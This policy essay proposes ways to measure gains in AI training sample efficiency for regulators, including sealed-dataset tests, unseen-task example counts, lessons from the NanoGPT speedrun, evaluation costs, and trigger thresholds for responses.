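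Some of the compute behind a model may not count toward compute thresholds. A company can train a large teacher model and use it to improve a small student, but thresholds usually cover only the student's training. The EU AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic text, but President Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force, did not.

If better pretraining methods were the only change, regulators could periodically lower their compute thresholds, or convert each run into the number of operations a fixed older method would have needed. For example, a run of 3 × 10^25 operations with a method four times as compute-efficient as the older one would count as 1.2 × 10^26. Both remedies need a trustworthy measurement of efficiency, and neither accounts for reasoning training or teacher models. Epoch AI still considers compute thresholds useful, because companies know roughly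 how much compute a run will take before it starts and auditors can check it afterwards.

Limits on compute would not stop researchers from finding more efficient methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 back to the papers that introduced them. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips, which is 2.5 million times less than California's compute threshold.

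About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100 chips, or to the number of operations used to train GPT-2. Nine needed almost no operations because they perform the same calculation faster. But for the other innovations, the number of operations used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, so each innovation took more compute to develop than they show. They also cover only published methods. Even so, an evaluator who waits for a training run to cross a threshold will usually start after researchers have developed and tried the new method.

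### Training on a sealed dataset

A direct test of sample efficiency keeps the data fixed and changes the method. A workable version has six steps:

1. **Seal the data.** Evaluators choose about a billion tokens of varied text for training, and separate text for measuring loss. The training text can be old, because every model starts with random parameters. But the company must not know which text it is, or it could choose settings that suit it.
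2. **Freeze a reference.** They take one public training recipe, tune it well and never change it again. They train it on increasing amounts of similar text, up to at least ten billion tokens, and fit a curve of loss against data.
3. **Take the company's current method.** The company provides the code it plans to use for its next large run. It may not bring in a pretrained model, or text that such a model wrote, since outside data could then go uncounted, as in some of the small-data experiments.
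4. **Train at several sizes.** Evaluators run the method on 100 million, 300 million and a billion tokens, with several random starting points at each size.
5. **Compute the multiplier.** They read off the reference curve how much data the old recipe would need for each loss. If the methods divide text into tokens differently, they compare loss per byte.
6. **Report the compute.** They then repeat the runs with no more compute than the reference uses on the same text.

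The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose the reference curve is

L = 2.00 + 1.60/D^0.30

where D is the number of distinct tokens in hundreds of millions.

| Distinct tokens | Reference loss | New method's loss | Tokens the reference would need | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.60 | 3.15 | 300 million | 3.0 |
| 300 million | 3.15 | 2.76 | 1.2 billion | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | 2.80 | 2.49 | 5.2 billion | 5.2 |

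In the last row, the new method's loss is 0.49 above the floor of 2.00. To reach the same loss, the reference would need D = (1.60/0.49)^(1/0.30), or about 52. That is 5.2 billion tokens, so the multiplier is 5.2.

The rise from 3.0 to 5.2 is more worrying than any single figure in the table. Each tenfold increase in data raises the multiplier about 1.7-fold. If this continued to 10 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of a frontier model, the multiplier would be about 45. That forecast is too far beyond the data to trust, but evaluators could check the next step by testing on 10 billion tokens, where the multiplier should be about 9 if the trend is real.

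Small errors also matter here. If the last loss were 0.01 higher, the multiplier would be 4.8, and if it were 0.01 lower, the multiplier would be 5.5. That is one reason to use several random starting points.

Runs with limited compute show whether a company could use the method on a large model. If limiting compute cuts the multiplier at a billion tokens from 5.2 to 1.5, most of the gain came from extra compute, and a company could not easily supply that much compute for trillions of tokens. If the multiplier falls only to 4, the method saves data without needing more chips, and a company could apply it to a large model almost immediately.

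### Counting examples on an unseen task

The sealed-dataset test would have missed the gains in the first reasoning models, because those gains came from reinforcement learning. A second test can count how many examples the finished model needs to learn something new.

Evaluators would invent several tasks, such as writing programs in a language with unusual rules or operating a simulation of a made-up machine. They would give the model 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 worked examples, and record how many it needs to reach 80% of a trained person's score. They would do this once with the examples in the prompt and once with fine-tuning, because a company might improve one kind of learning without the other.

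A model that reaches 80% with no examples already knows the task, or something very close to it, so evaluators would have to discard that result. They would also need to keep the model's tools and memory the same across tests, since changes in setup greatly affected scores on ARC-AGI-3. They should also report the compute used and the number of practice attempts, because a model given ten examples might use them to practice thousands of times.

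To track sample efficiency over several years, evaluators need comparable results. Anthropic's internal test, in which each new model tries to make the same training code run faster, is a useful precedent. According to Tom's Hardware, the speed-up rose from about 3-fold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The fixed task makes those figures easy to compare, but a task used for years can end up in training data. Evaluators could instead retire each task after use and run a few older models on the new tasks for comparison.

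Suppose the previous model needed 240 examples on the median task and the new one needs 30. Testing both on the same fresh tasks would show whether this eightfold drop came from the model or from easier questions.

The tasks can also stand in for tests of dangerous skills. Evaluators could plant flaws in software written in the invented language and see how many examples a model needs before it finds them reliably. This would give them some evidence of how quickly the model picks up hacking skills, and they wouldn't have to assemble a dataset that someone could steal and misuse. The substitute would be imperfect because real attacks depend on knowledge of real systems.

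### What public contests reveal and miss

Public contests with fixed data and open code already provide something like the sealed-dataset test. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which the Slowrun is named after, people train a small model to a loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as they can with eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time about 31-fold, from 45 to 1.43 minutes.

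The speedrun measures time, so faster code can win without any gain in sample efficiency. But each record comes with its code, so anyone can trace where the improvement came from. Techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries gave a speed-up of about 6.7 times, adaptations of existing ideas gave 3 times, and new ideas gave only 1.6 times. One record was about 30% faster than the previous one, mainly because of a newly released library.

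New ideas have become more common in the speedrun, accounting for one of the first 20 records and a third of the later ones. The early one was the Muon optimizer, and someone following the speedrun could have seen it there before developers used it to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

Four records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent noticed that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contestants had missed. These entries are hard to interpret because the contest doesn't record failed attempts, how much compute the agents used, or how closely people guided them. The agents may also have learned relevant tricks from public code in their training data.

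As with BabyLM, the main weakness is that companies don't have to enter their best methods, so a year without progress would show only that public research had slowed. The model in this track also has just 124 million parameters, and some methods that help at that size do little for larger models.

Contest entries would still be useful as a second reference in the sealed-dataset test, because evaluators could run the best public recipe on the same text as the company's method. If both had a multiplier of 6, the company would probably be using ideas already in wide use. If the company reached 20 with the same compute, it would have found something the public hadn't.

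### Can a company take the test without giving away its method?

Evaluators could run the tests on the company's own machines and publish only the multiplier, the compute and the sizes of the datasets. Rivals would learn much less from these figures than from a description of the method, but they would still learn that a large gain is possible, which might encourage them to look for it. Publishing the multiplier as a range, such as 3 to 10, after a few months' delay would reduce this risk, as long as the government got the exact figure immediately.

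The company and the evaluators should agree on all this before the first run. Bot Mutiny reports that halfway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed this, and any agreement should give evaluators the right to disclose a cancelled test. Otherwise, a company could withdraw whenever it expected an alarming result.

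Theft is a more serious problem than publication. The parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes, but the code for a training method may fit in a short email. If the method also needs little data and few chips, many groups could use a stolen copy. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working inside the company's secure systems and keeping no copies. No comparable remedy exists for ideas that employees take to another company.

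A company that wanted to avoid attention could submit last year's method. To catch this, evaluators would need to compare the submitted code with the code used in the company's latest large training run, and check the test result against the company's small experiments. A company that wanted to impress investors might tune its method for the test, so evaluators would need a new sealed dataset for every round.

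A company could truthfully say that its method doesn't work from scratch, for example because it depends on text written by an earlier model. Evaluators would then learn little about its real training from the sealed-dataset test and would have to rely on the unseen tasks.

### What would it cost?

Training a reference model with 300 million parameters on 6 billion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10^19 operations, or 7 to 8 hours on one H100 running at 40% of its capacity. If the company's method needs eight times as much compute for its largest run, the whole illustration above would take a few hundred chip-hours. That would cost less than $1,000 at about $2 an hour, the price implied by Q Labs' figures for the Slowrun.

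A larger test, with ten times as much text and a model ten times as large, takes a hundred times as much compute and costs up to $100,000. A regulator could still afford that, and evaluators would need the larger test only when the small one showed a multiplier that grew with size.

Labor would probably cost more than compute. METR's assessment took about half a person-year for one company, and evaluators would also have to invent new tasks and train human testers for every round.

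### How to limit false alarms

Evaluators can use each test to check the other. In the earlier example of a warning sign, 5 of every 100 new models brought a dangerous jump, and the indicator caught four of them while raising nine or ten false alarms. If evaluators added a second, equally accurate test with independent errors, and sounded an alarm only when both tests gave a warning, they would raise only about one false alarm but catch about three of the five jumps.

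In practice, a change in the company's code or tools could affect both tests, so their errors would not be fully independent and the gain would be smaller than calculated. Requiring the tests to agree would also mean missing an extra jump. It therefore makes sense to respond to one unusual result with a measure that takes few resources, and to require agreement only for measures that take many.

### What should happen after a high reading?

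A company needs to decide in advance what counts as a high reading, as Anthropic's experience with its early warning threshold for automated research shows. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

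According to Brinsa, Anthropic estimated in the public version of its August report that AI sped up research less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. After METR's assessment came out in November, Ajeya Cotra of METR judged that the threshold had been crossed.

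A useful trigger has to specify how to treat uncertainty. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A trigger set at 2 would not have gone off if it were based on the best estimate alone or required the whole interval to lie above 2, but it would have gone off if only the upper end had to pass 2. That last, more cautious rule suits responses that take little effort, such as repeating a test, while delaying a training run calls for stronger evidence.

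The following sample-efficiency triggers would be a reasonable starting point. Evaluators could adjust the numbers after a year of regular tests, once they know how much the readings normally vary.

| Reading | Response |
|---|---|
| The multiplier is 1.5 times the previous reading | Repeat the test on a second sealed dataset within two weeks |
| The multiplier has doubled on both datasets, or the model needs half as many examples on unseen tasks | Test for dangerous skills, including after light fine-tuning, and restrict access to the training code |
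| Both have happened, and the multiplier grows with the dataset | Tell the government and run a larger sealed-dataset test before starting the next big training run |
| Tests then show that a model can learn a dangerous skill from a few examples | Hold back release and wide internal use until safeguards work |

The first three responses are mostly ways to find out more, because a high multiplier doesn't identify a dangerous skill. Only the last requires a company to hold back a finished model, and it depends on direct evidence that the model could do harm. A flat multiplier doesn't justify cutting back on other tests, since a company can still improve its models with new data or reinforcement learning.

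Companies should take these measurements every few months, and whenever they plan to use a substantially new method in a large run. Waiting until a product launch would be too late, because a model can already be used to help build its successor by the time most employees have access to it. METR's timeline therefore used the date on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which also let it include models that the company never released.
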